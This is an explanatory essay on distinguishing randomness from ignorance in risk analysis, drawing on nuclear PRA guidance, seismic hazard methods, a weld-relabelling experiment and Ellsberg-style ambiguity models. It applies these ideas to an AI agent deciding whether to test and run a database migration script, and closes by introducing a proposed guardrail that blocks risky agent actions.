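Analysts rarely quantify completeness uncertainty. For some known omissions no accepted method exists, and for others the work would take more resources than it seems worth. Analysts can sometimes show that a known omission doesn't matter by making pessimistic assumptions about it and finding that the risk is still small, but they can't do this for an omission nobody has recognized. For those, Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, several layers of protection, and monitoring after a change, none of which requires anyone to identify the failure in advance.

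NUREG-1150 shows how large an omission can be. The Reactor Safety Study had also analyzed the Surry plant about 15 years earlier. Engineers later recognized that failed pump seals could drain coolant from the reactor, and including those failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. The total core damage frequency still fell, largely because of other improvements at the plant. But belief distributions over the leaks that the first study considered could not have covered the ones it left out. The NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 per year, because events the study left out could matter more than those it included.

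The current guidance, the 2017 first revision of NUREG-1855 by Drouin and colleagues, keeps this structure. In August 2026, the web page for the original version, the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2009), still listed the 2017 revision as the latest. Nearly all of the guidance concerns the three kinds of ignorance, because the PRA model already represents randomness. Plant operators mostly compare the mean of the distribution with the regulator's guideline. In a typical PRA, the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles because a small chance of a very high frequency pulls it upward.

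Drouin and colleagues expect wider belief distributions for new reactor designs, because some of the components have no operating history and analysts will have to borrow data from other industries or rely on experts. In August 2026 the NRC announced a revised trial guide for designs not cooled by ordinary water, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026).

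### Intervals and probability boxes

Some risk analysts think that a belief distribution overstates what is known when it is based on hardly any evidence. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information. Bayesians reply that a single probability distribution can represent uncertainty from any source.

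Suppose an agent's developers know only that a script fails independently on each run, with a probability between 0.5% and 1.5%. A Bayesian might treat the two extremes as equally likely. The chance of no failures in 100 runs would then be the average of 0.995¹⁰⁰ and 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 41%. A critic would ask what justifies the equal weights. Without them, the developers can say only that the chance is between 22% and 61%.

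A probability box, or p-box, extends this reasoning to every possible outcome. For each number of failures, it gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of seeing that many or fewer. In the example, the bounds are 22% and 61% for zero failures, and 56% and 91% for at most one. On a graph, the bounds form two curves that rise from left to right. The gap between the curves represents ignorance, and their rise represents randomness. If the developers learned the exact failure rate, the curves would merge into one. If nothing were random and the developers knew only that some fixed quantity lay between two values, the box would be a rectangle.

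P-boxes can also represent ignorance about dependence. If two components each have a 1% chance of failing and nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 1%. An analyst who multiplies the two chances to get 1 in 10,000 is assuming that the failures are independent.

But the bounds may be too wide to support a decision. If a safety limit falls inside the box, the analyst can't tell whether exceeding it is likely or nearly impossible, because a p-box gives no weight to one possibility over another. An analyst who knows that the middle of a range is more plausible than its ends would lose that information by using a p-box. The US Environmental Protection Agency has used p-boxes to assess chemical contamination at the Housatonic River, but reactor regulators have mostly kept to distributions. The NRC's guidance allows a simple interval for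 less demanding applications, while Drouin and colleagues object that an interval is poorly suited to calculations through a whole PRA. Since the 1980s, researchers have developed algorithms for carrying bounds through arithmetic, so this objection is weaker against p-boxes than against intervals used informally.

### What earthquake analysts display

Unlike reactor analysts, earthquake analysts estimate how often the ground at a given site will shake harder than each possible level. They plot the results as a hazard curve, with the strength of shaking on one axis and the yearly probability of exceeding it on the other. Each set of assumptions about where earthquakes start and how the shaking travels gives its own curve.

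According to the National Academies review, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) recommended in 1997 that analysts separate randomness from ignorance throughout a study, estimate how much each source of uncertainty contributes, carry the ignorance through to the final hazard estimate, and show it in full to users. Users would see a family of curves. Each fractile curve marks one percentile of belief, such as the median or the 95th percentile, at every level of shaking. The mean curve averages over all the assumptions.

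A hazard study draws on many experts, and SSHAC wanted the final curves to represent the uncertainty of the informed scientific community as a whole. Experts would discuss each other's models, and a person or team responsible for the study would combine their judgments, giving less weight to outliers if necessary.

SSHAC argued that separating the two kinds of uncertainty would make results easier to communicate and more complete, and would impose discipline on analysts. But the committee, whose members included Apostolakis, conceded that the division was somewhat arbitrary and cited de Finetti's view that there is only one kind. The National Academies panel objected that the fractile curves therefore depend on an arbitrary modeling choice. Analysts can test how much the curves depend on that choice in a given study.

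### One weld, eight sets of labels

Unwin and colleagues ran such a test at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as part of a US Department of Energy program called Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization (RISMC), which used physical models of aging reactor parts. In an ordinary PRA, convention settles many of the labels. There is no such convention for the equations in a physical model, whose inputs are uncertain for various reasons, so the analyst has to decide which uncertainties are random. Some people in the field thought this decision hardly mattered as long as it didn't change the conclusions, and Unwin and colleagues wanted to know whether it did.

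The model describes a weld in a pipe connected to the pressurizer, the vessel that controls pressure in a reactor's cooling system. It calculates when a crack starts, how deep the crack is after 60 years, and what pressure would then rupture the pipe. The inputs include residual stress, which welding leaves in the metal, and flow stress, which measures how much load the metal can bear before it gives way. Two exponents in the equations control how the timing of cracks varies and how strongly stress speeds their growth.

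The researchers labeled the inputs in eight different ways:

| Case | What the researchers treated as ignorance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | All the main inputs |
| 3 | Residual stress and flow stress |
| 4 | Residual stress, flow stress and the two exponents |
| 5 | The two exponents |
| 6 | Residual stress |
| 7 | Flow stress |
| 8 | The parameters of the distributions for residual stress and flow stress |

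They treated the remaining uncertainty as randomness. Some things stayed random in every case, including the crack's location around the pipe. Across the first seven cases, each input kept the same probability distribution and only the labels changed. In Case 8, the stresses varied at random according to distributions that were themselves partly unknown.

For each case, the computer made 3,000 outer draws of the unknowns and, for each outer draw, 3,000 inner draws of the random quantities, giving nine million rupture pressures. The researchers then summarized these in four ways that a decision maker might use.

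The first was to pool all nine million results and ignore the labels. The eight pooled distributions were virtually identical. In the first seven cases, the share of simulated welds that cracked within 60 years ranged only from 96.17% to 96.26%. Unwin and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem trivial. If the inputs have the same distributions and the analysis ignores the labels, the results should differ only by sampling error.

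The second summary did depend on the labels. For each outer draw, the researchers averaged the 3,000 rupture pressures from the inner loop, which gave a belief distribution over the mean rupture pressure. A cautious engineer might base a decision on the low end of this distribution, using the value that the mean exceeds with 95% probability. Relabeling the inputs changed that value by more than 30 megapascals (MPa) between cases, about twice the modeled pipe's normal operating pressure of 15.5 MPa.

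The reason is clear from a standard formula for variance. If Y is the rupture pressure and U stands for everything in the outer loop, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | U]) + E[Var(Y | U)]

The left side is the total spread, which does not depend on the labels. The first term on the right is the spread of the means across outer draws, and the second is the average spread within an outer draw. When residual stress is labeled randomness, each inner loop averages over high and low values, so the means stay close together. When it is labeled ignorance, all 3,000 inner draws share one value, so a high value shifts their mean. Labeling an input as ignorance therefore moves variance from the second term to the first, which usually lowers the cautious threshold. In the experiment, the results fell into two clusters according to the label on residual stress, one of the most influential inputs.

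The third summary used low percentiles of the inner-loop results instead of their means. This was difficult because about 17% of all the rupture pressures were zero, meaning a crack had gone right through the wall. Unwin and colleagues tried a less extreme version, taking the 25th percentile of belief about the 25th percentile of rupture pressure. The cases then agreed somewhat better, but not well enough for them to call the result robust. The fourth summary was a set of scatter plots, which also differed between the two cases they compared.

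They concluded that, in models of this kind, decisions based on separating the two types of uncertainty would probably not hold in general if the uncertainties were relabeled. Anyone who thinks the distinction is real would therefore need a better basis for assigning the labels. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013), a conference paper, repeats the conclusion, but it comes from the same project, so it adds little independent support.

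One demonstration model is enough to show that labels can affect a cautious threshold, but not how often they do or how large the effect usually is. The 30 MPa figure depends on this weld and on the distributions the researchers chose. Several of those allowed 10% either side of a published value because the researchers had little other information. A model without one dominant uncertain input might show a much smaller shift. But the variance formula applies to any model whose output has a finite variance. An analyst who moves an influential input from one loop to the other can change the spread of the means without anyone learning anything new about the weld.

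## When one probability is enough for a decision

In the weld experiment, relabeling the inputs moved the cautious threshold but left the pooled results almost unchanged. An engineer who decided from the pooled results alone would not have needed the labels, and a standard argument in decision theory implies that everyone should decide that way.

### Why the source of a risk might not matter

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The argument has two premises:

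1. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
2. When a single action might cause some harm, its expected utility depends on the mean risk and on nothing else about the agent's uncertainty.

If both are true, an agent should treat two actions alike whenever they have the same possible outcomes and the same mean risk, whether the risk comes from randomness or ignorance.

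*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the practice of averaging losses over one's own beliefs to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1951. One alternative is the minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Some people reject expected utility when the odds are unknown, but the argument for relying on one probability has problems even for people who accept expected utility.

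The premise about mean risk is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose running the script has utility a if all goes well and b if it corrupts records. If the failure rate is r, the expected utility is (1 − r)a + rb. Plotted against r, this is a straight line, so averaging it over any beliefs about r gives the same answer as using their mean, m:

E[(1 − r)a + rb] = (1 − m)a + mb

The spread of the beliefs doesn't appear on the right-hand side, only m, which is 1% in both case R and case I.

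Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same conclusion with the example of nuclear plant failures. He imagined a "definitive number" that an analyst would adopt as the probability of failure if they learned it. To be consistent, an analyst who doesn't know that number must use the mean of their beliefs about it as the probability of a single event. Some people had suggested using the median instead. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows more generally that, in a known environment, a risk-neutral agent (one that maximizes average utility) needs only the probabilities of the possible states, given what it has observed.

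Official guidance in fields from terrorism to health urges risk analysts to quantify how unsure they are about their probabilities. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that this is wasted effort when someone has to make a final decision with the information already available.

### A coin under someone's hand

The National Academies panel that reviewed SSHAC's earthquake methods supported the argument with the example of a bet on a fair coin. The panel classed all the uncertainty before the toss as randomness. It classed all the uncertainty after the toss, while the result is still hidden, as ignorance, because the coin has already landed. The panel thought a rational person would bet the same way at both times.

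Daniele Veneziano, an engineer at MIT whose work the panel relied on, used the same example when he advised the US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2000) about the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain. Before the toss, the bettor is certain that heads has a frequency of 0.5. After the toss, the frequency is either 0 or 1, and the bettor gives each a probability of one half. The two belief distributions are very different, but both have a mean of 0.5.

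Someone who bets differently before the toss and after it, while the coin is still covered, can lose money however the coin lands. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar on heads, and a bettor values it at 50 cents before the toss but only 40 cents once the coin is covered. The bettor would buy the ticket for 50 cents and sell it back for 40, losing 10 cents without having learned anything about the result.

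Veneziano stressed that the rules of the game must forbid peeking. A bettor can peek only after the coin has been tossed. If they may do so before deciding whether to buy a 50-cent ticket, they will buy only when they see heads. They gain 50 cents half the time, so a peek is worth 25 cents on average.

### Means and percentiles

The panel's objection that fractile curves depend on an arbitrary modeling choice is also relevant to which number a decision maker should use. Analysts studying a site in the eastern United States could treat earthquakes as random events with a constant average rate across broad zones, or they could model individual faults, whose number, locations and stresses nobody knows. Because analysts know so little about the faults, both models give about the same mean hazard. But the fault model attributes to ignorance much of the uncertainty that the zone model attributes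 to chance, so the fractile curves, including the median, differ greatly.

The migration script gives an extreme example. These are the summaries of each agent's beliefs about the failure rate:

| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case R | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Case I | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

People usually choose the 95th percentile to be cautious, but in case I it makes the script look perfectly safe, while the 99.5th percentile makes it look certain to fail. An evaluator who models databases as random draws from a population could replace the case I figures with the case R figures without learning anything about this database, but the mean would stay at 1%.

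*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* recommends the mean whenever a decision requires a single summary of the hazard. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, mention that in practice designers use either the mean or the 84th-percentile curve.

Relabeling randomness as ignorance, or the reverse, doesn't change the mean, but becoming more unsure can. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe a 1992 comparison, by the engineer Allin Cornell, of two sets of studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The median hazard curves for a given site were broadly similar, but one set had much wider fractiles and therefore significantly higher means. If beliefs about a frequency follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the frequency's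 natural logarithm. Raising σ from 1 to 2 with the median fixed raises the mean from 1.6 to 7.4 times the median. An analyst who uses the mean therefore still has to estimate the total uncertainty, but doesn't have to divide it into randomness and ignorance.

Even people who agree on using the mean can disagree about what to average. Suppose two equally credible models put the shaking that a site exceeds once in 10,000 years at 0.2 g and 0.6 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Averaging the shaking gives 0.4 g. If doubling the shaking makes it four times rarer in both models, the mean yearly probability of exceeding 0.4 g is 1.25 in 10,000, and it falls to 1 in 10,000 at about 0.45 g. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) suggests that averaging the shaking may be more rational, given how engineers use these results in design. The expected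 utility argument favors averaging the probabilities, because expected losses are calculated by multiplying losses by probabilities.

### A hundred runs

The proof that only the mean matters relied on linearity and covered only one run. Suppose the agent runs the script every night for 100 nights, using a new batch of records for the same database each time, and nobody checks the results until the end.

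| After 100 runs | Case R | Case I |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of corrupted runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one corrupted run | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are corrupted | Effectively zero | 1% |

In case R, the chance of at least one corruption is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In case I, it is the chance that the script is incompatible with the database. For any beliefs about the failure rate r, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

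1 − E[(1 − r)ⁿ]

For n greater than 1, this is nonlinear in r, so the spread of beliefs affects its average. Howard shows that the probability of a given number of failures in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n moments of the belief distribution, the averages of r, r² and so on up to rⁿ. For two runs, the average of r² is the chance that both fail, as it was for the two valves with a shared failure probability.

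The agent still can't tell which case is worse without knowing how the harm adds up. If each corrupted run costs 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 in both cases, and a risk-neutral agent should be indifferent. If only the first corruption costs anything, the expected loss is about 634 in case R and only 10 in case I. But if the business could recover from a few bad batches and would fail after ten, case I is much worse, because the chance of ruin is 1%, compared with less than one in a million in case R.

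### Many copies of one agent

Even if each user runs a popular agent only once, its developers may face thousands of runs at the same time. Suppose 10,000 users each have the agent migrate a database on the same day. If every migration has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the number of failures will rarely be far from 100. If the 1% is instead the chance that every copy of the agent shares a flaw that always corrupts records, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 10,000.

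Both situations have an expected total of 100 failures. Suppose the developer's staff can repair 200 databases in time to avoid lasting damage. Independent failures would almost never exceed that number. A shared flaw, which has a 1% chance of existing, would leave 9,800 databases unrepaired, for an expected total of 98. Adding staff would help little, but giving the agent to a few users first and watching the results would reveal the flaw.

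The risk across many runs depends on whether the failures share a cause. If 100 databases each have an independent 1% chance of being incompatible, the chance of at least one failure is again 63%, even though the agent's uncertainty about each one comes from ignorance. The agent needs to know whether an unknown concerns a single database or something all the runs share, such as the script or the model.

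Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often agents fail together. In their main experiment of 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed rules scored the results. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If two agents each failed half the time, independently of each other, both would fail on only a third of such missions. Replacing one agent's model with a different one significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing the replacement from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

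Some of the dependence could come from the handoff or from missions that are hard for any model. But the effect of changing the model suggests that sharing a model contributes too. Developers who check an agent with a second copy and multiply the two failure rates will overestimate their protection.

If we don't assume that agents succeed or fail independently, the range for their combined chance of success can be too wide to be useful, as with p-boxes. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time and all four must succeed, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 75%. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by measuring how often agents succeed or fail together. In one system with four stages, adding four such measurements to the ten they already had raised the guaranteed minimum chance of success from about 25% to 41%.

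Agents' ordinary failures mix the two cases. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 73 simulated aircraft emergency tasks. In 31% of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 59% of its runs. If every run had the same independent 59% chance of success, the model would have solved about 21% of tasks all three times. It solved 42.5%, which suggests that much of its success or failure depended on the task. Qwen3.7-Max had almost the same overall success rate but solved 51% of tasks all three times.

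*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports an agent closer to case I. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the agent had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78% to 79% with two other models. But three runs would usually miss a rare harm. A task that fails independently in 1% of runs would still succeed three times in a row 97% of the time.

### Testing before running

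Now suppose the agent has only one migration to do but can first test the script in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the database where mistakes do no harm. The real run is worth 5, whether or not it also corrupts records. Corruption subtracts 1,000 from that value and testing subtracts 1. In case I the test shows for certain whether the real run would corrupt records, but in case R it gives no information about the real run.

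| Choice | Case R | Case I |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the database alone | 0 | 0 |
| Run the script untested | −5 | −5 |
| Test, then run only if that is worthwhile | −1 | 3.95 |

Running the script without testing it is worth 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5 in both cases. In case I, testing first subtracts 1 but has a 99% chance of showing that the script is safe to run, so it is worth 0.99 × 5 − 1 = 3.95. In case R, running the script is still worth −5 after the test, so the agent shouldn't run it and loses 1 by testing. The mean risk is 1% in both cases, but the best choice is to test in case I and to leave the database alone in case R.

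The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. For the test in case I it is 4.95, so the agent should run a decisive test or consult the administrator as long as the resources this takes are worth no more than that. Howard compares a clairvoyant who can foresee the event with one who knows only the definitive number, which here is the failure rate. The first is always worth at least as much as the second. In case I, the two are equally valuable. In case R, knowing whether this run will fail would also be worth 4.95, but knowing the failure rate is worth nothing because the agent already knows it.

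Ignorance alone does not justify a test. If the loss from a corruption were only 100, running the script untested would be worth 4, slightly more than the 3.95 from testing first. With the other numbers unchanged, testing first is better only when the loss exceeds 105.

The test also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose it detects only a share d of incompatible databases, perhaps because the copy lacks some of the original's date formats, and the agent runs the script whenever the test passes. The expected value is then 9.95d − 6, which is positive only if the test detects at least about 60% of incompatible databases. A test that detected half of them would waste money, because even after a pass the remaining risk would be just over 0.5%, slightly too high to justify running the script.

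An ordinary run can serve as a test if someone checks the result. In the example of the 100 nightly runs, each run is worth 5 and each corruption is worth −1,000. If nobody checks until the end, the expected value of the whole series is −500 in both cases. If the agent checks after the first night and stops if it finds corruption, the expected value in case I rises to about 485. The first run has a negative expected value by itself, but it is worth making because of what the agent learns about the other 99. In case R, the agent learns nothing about later runs from a clean first night, so it should not start.

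Most real situations lie between these extremes. Howard points out that seeing a coin land heads should raise someone's probability of heads on the next toss, unless they are completely sure the coin is fair. In his numerical example, the failure of one nuclear plant significantly raises the probability that another in the same group will fail. If an agent thinks a script's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, one failure should raise its estimate for the next run from 1% to 1.25%, whereas in case I one failure raises the estimate to 100%.

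*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* uses this reasoning to define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss. The decisive test can therefore reduce the agent's uncertainty by 4.95 in case I and by nothing in case R. If the loss from a corruption were 100 instead of 1,000, the figure for case I would be 0.95, with no change in the agent's beliefs about the database. Reducible uncertainty in this sense depends on the stakes as well as on what the agent knows.

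*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes a way to decide what to investigate. In some cases, analysts should first average the utility over the random quantities, then study how that average changes with the things they could learn, such as the highest water level a levee can withstand. In the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, the earthquake panel accepts that separating randomness from ignorance helps with choosing where to collect data and with eliciting expert opinion. It doubts whether the separation helps people who use the final hazard estimate.

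### When the estimate may change later

Even those users may need more than the mean. According to a 1995 paper by Veneziano that the panel cites, decisions should depend only on the mean hazard's current value if the mean will stay the same throughout a project's life. If it may change, they should also depend on how it could fluctuate. It matters how much of today's uncertainty new evidence might resolve while the decision still has consequences. The total alone doesn't determine this, because some of the uncertainty may never be resolved.

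The panel illustrates this with the cost of retrofitting, or strengthening a structure after it is built. Suppose a regulator requires a plant's mean yearly risk of serious earthquake damage to stay below 1.5 in 10,000, and today's estimate is 1 in 10,000. If no new evidence is coming, the plant will continue to meet the limit. But suppose research will soon change the estimate to either 0.2 or 1.8 in 10,000, with equal probability. The average must still be 1 in 10,000, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

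If the estimate rises, the owner must retrofit the plant for, say, $60 million. Making it stronger during construction would cost $20 million and avoid any later retrofit. The expected cost of waiting is $30 million, so the owner should build the stronger plant now, even though today's mean meets the limit. A fall in the estimate would not compensate for a rise, because the owner can't recover money already spent on the building. Veneziano told the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board that people are right to feel uncomfortable relying on the mean alone in such situations, which he said included Yucca Mountain. The repository had to last for thousands of years, and he thought that at least 99% of the uncertainty about it was ignorance.

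The panel suggested reporting each participating expert's mean hazard instead of trying to calculate these future fluctuations, which it thought would take even more elaborate analysis than SSHAC's method. Each expert's mean is insensitive to the choice between zones and faults, and the spread between experts gives some idea of how far the community's estimate might move. The panel admitted that this works only to the extent that later evidence proves one of the present experts right.

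Veneziano's result also applies to the migration script. In case R, the estimate stays at 1% however many runs the agent observes, while in case I a single test or run moves it to 0 or 100%. The difference between the cases therefore affects expected utility when an agent will repeat a choice, when many choices depend on the same unknown, or when the agent can wait and learn more. When the agent must decide whether to do a single run using only what it knows now, the two cases have the same expected utility. Anyone who thinks case I calls for more caution even then has to reject the premise that a rational agent maximizes expected utility.

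## Whether ignorance calls for extra caution

Many people choose differently when they don't know the odds, and some economists think they are right to. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In his examples, people make a single bet and can't learn more first, so neither repetition nor the value of information can explain their choices.

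### Ellsberg's urns

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, but you don't know how many there are of each. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you win $100 if you bet correctly on its color. You first choose between betting on red and betting on black. Then, for the same urn, you choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

Ellsberg found that people very often preferred red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Both times they took the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". But no set of probabilities fits both choices, because together they imply

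P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. Someone who suspected that the urn held few black balls would bet on red, and also on "red or yellow".

The choices also violate what Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount shouldn't affect which bet you prefer. A yellow ball pays nothing under either bet in Ellsberg's first choice and $100 under either bet in the second. Only that payment has changed, yet many people switch from red to black.

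A second example uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they bet on red or black. Seeing a sample of two balls from the unknown urn, one of each color, made them only somewhat less reluctant to use it.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but he gave people time to reconsider. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, stuck to Savage's principles. Others had believed in the principles and were dismayed to find they still wanted to violate them. Savage himself was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him. Later experiments have generally confirmed the pattern when people bet to win prizes. When people stand to lose money, which is closer to the problem of harm, some experiments find that most prefer the unknown odds. The popularity of Ellsberg's choices therefore only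 weakly supports extra caution about harm.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of someone's information about the odds, which depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts. This is narrower than epistemic uncertainty. Someone betting on a fair coin that has landed and is hidden under a hand has epistemic uncertainty about the result, but hardly any ambiguity, because their information about the odds is excellent.

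Whether Case I is ambiguous depends on the evidence behind the 1% estimate. If records of thousands of migrations show that the script is incompatible with one in a hundred databases of this type, and the agent knows nothing else about its own database, the estimate is almost as well supported as the odds on the coin. If the agent based the estimate on a vague impression of the documentation, it is highly ambiguous. People who share Ellsberg's intuitions therefore have a reason to be wary of poorly supported probabilities, but not of every unknown fact.

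### Two rules for unknown odds

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each action by its worst plausible probability. If C is the set of probability distributions that the decision maker considers plausible, and u is utility, the value of an action a is

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

For each action, the decision maker calculates the expected utility under every distribution in C and takes the lowest value, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The rule therefore favors red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which are the choices people usually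 make.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005. It gives each plausible distribution P a weight μ(P), which represents the strength of belief in it, and applies a function φ to each expected utility before averaging:

V(a) = Σ μ(P) φ(E_P[u(a)])

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility. If φ is concave (it flattens as utility rises), bad possibilities count for more than good ones, so a spread of possible expected utilities is a disadvantage. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the many other models economists have since developed.

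Suppose an agent must choose between two migration scripts. Script A has a known 2% chance of corrupting records. Script B's chance is somewhere between 0% and 3%. The agent thinks it is 0% with probability 2/3 and 3% with probability 1/3, so the mean risk is 1%. Corruption costs 1,000, and the scripts are otherwise equally good. For the concave rule, a simple φ raises each expected loss to a power, such as 2 or 3. The agent then prefers the script with the lower score.

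| Rule | Script A | Script B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 20 | 10 | B |
| Worst-case expected loss | 20 | 30 | A |
| Concave rule, squared losses | 400 | 300 | B |
| Concave rule, cubed losses | 8,000 | 9,000 | A |

An agent that uses the worst-case rule accepts twice the mean risk to avoid the unknown odds. Under the concave rule, the choice depends on how strongly φ penalizes large expected losses, and the choice switches at a power of about 2.7. The scripts don't determine the right power, so someone has to decide how much caution they want.

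The same rules also treat the original two cases differently. If the agent squares expected losses, case R scores 10², or 100, and case I scores 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000, so the agent would treat case I like a known risk of 10%. Under the worst-case rule, if the agent keeps both possible failure rates in C, it would treat corruption in case I as certain.

### Reversed plans and refused tests

The rules cause trouble when an agent makes decisions in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show this with an urn like Ellsberg's in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published the next year as *The ambiguity aversion literature*.

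Suppose an agent that uses the worst-case rule will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent will be told so and then bet on red or black. Before the draw, it plans to bet on black, because that plan wins with a probability of 2/3 whatever the mixture. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case rule now favors red, so the agent abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for this news.

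An agent that foresees the reversal would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing the news about the ball. Committing to "black or yellow" has a worst-case value of about $67, while hearing the news and then switching to red has a worst-case value of about $33. An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal can lose money whatever color comes up. It might turn down a free bet on "red or yellow" and pay $1 for the arrangement that lets it choose black later. When it then switches to red, it holds the bet it could have had for free and is $1 poorer.

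Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe two main replies from supporters of these rules. Marciano Siniscalchi's agents predict their own reversals and plan around them. This prevents the certain loss, but the agents are still averse to information. Eran Hanany and Klibanoff instead change how agents revise their beliefs, so that the agents keep to their original plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such agents let money they have already spent influence their choices. Suppose an agent can pay $30 in advance to make yellow a winning color. If it pays, it plans to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow, and if it doesn't pay, it plans to bet on red. To keep to the first plan, the agent must stop considering mixtures with fewer than 15 black balls. Its beliefs about the urn then depend on whether it has spent the $30, even though the evidence is the same.

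How damaging this is depends on what makes a choice rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein adopt Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, which says a rational choice is one that people don't regret after someone explains its consequences. Many of Ellsberg's respondents passed that test for single bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think few would pass it after seeing the consequences for later choices.

For an AI agent, the effect on testing matters more than consistency for its own sake. In case I of the earlier sandbox example, the best choice was to run a test at a loss of 1. But an agent that judges each option by its worst possible failure rate would skip that test, even though it would settle whether the script is compatible at a small loss. In the worst case the script is incompatible, so testing it loses 1, while leaving the database alone loses 0.

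### Who sets the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's results to a good habit that people apply in the wrong place. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have arranged the odds in their favor, so it makes sense to decline. Dillow (2026), in *On ambiguity*, describes Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger's similar argument that people dislike betting against someone who knows more than they do. Dillow doubts that this is the whole explanation, because investors eagerly buy newly floated shares from sellers who know much more about the company.

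If the explanation is even partly right, an agent should consider where its ignorance comes from. Nobody chose the database's date format to defeat the migration script, but a stranger who sends the agent a script and asks it to skip the tests might well have chosen that script to cause harm. The agent can account for this possibility within expected utility by raising its probability of harm, without a separate penalty for ignorance.

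### Drawing the boundary and choosing the set

A penalty for ignorance also depends on how an analyst separates ignorance from randomness. Under the squaring rule, an evaluator who counted the incompatibility in case I as random would lower the script's score from 10,000 to 100 with no new information. The cautious threshold in the weld experiment moved for a similar reason. A defender of the penalty can reply that it should apply only to ambiguous probabilities, so moving a well-supported 1% from one category to the other shouldn't matter. But then someone has to judge how well supported each probability is.

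The worst-case rule needs a similar judgment about which probabilities are plausible. In Ellsberg's urn, the number of black balls must be between 0 and 60, but a real script comes with no such limits. Between scripts A and B, an agent that considers failure rates up to 3% plausible prefers A, while one that considers only rates up to 1.9% plausible prefers B. If the agent rules nothing out, the worst case is almost always disaster.

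### A guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose the set. The paper aims at building a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail can't calculate the true probability of harm because that depends on how the world works, which is uncertain.

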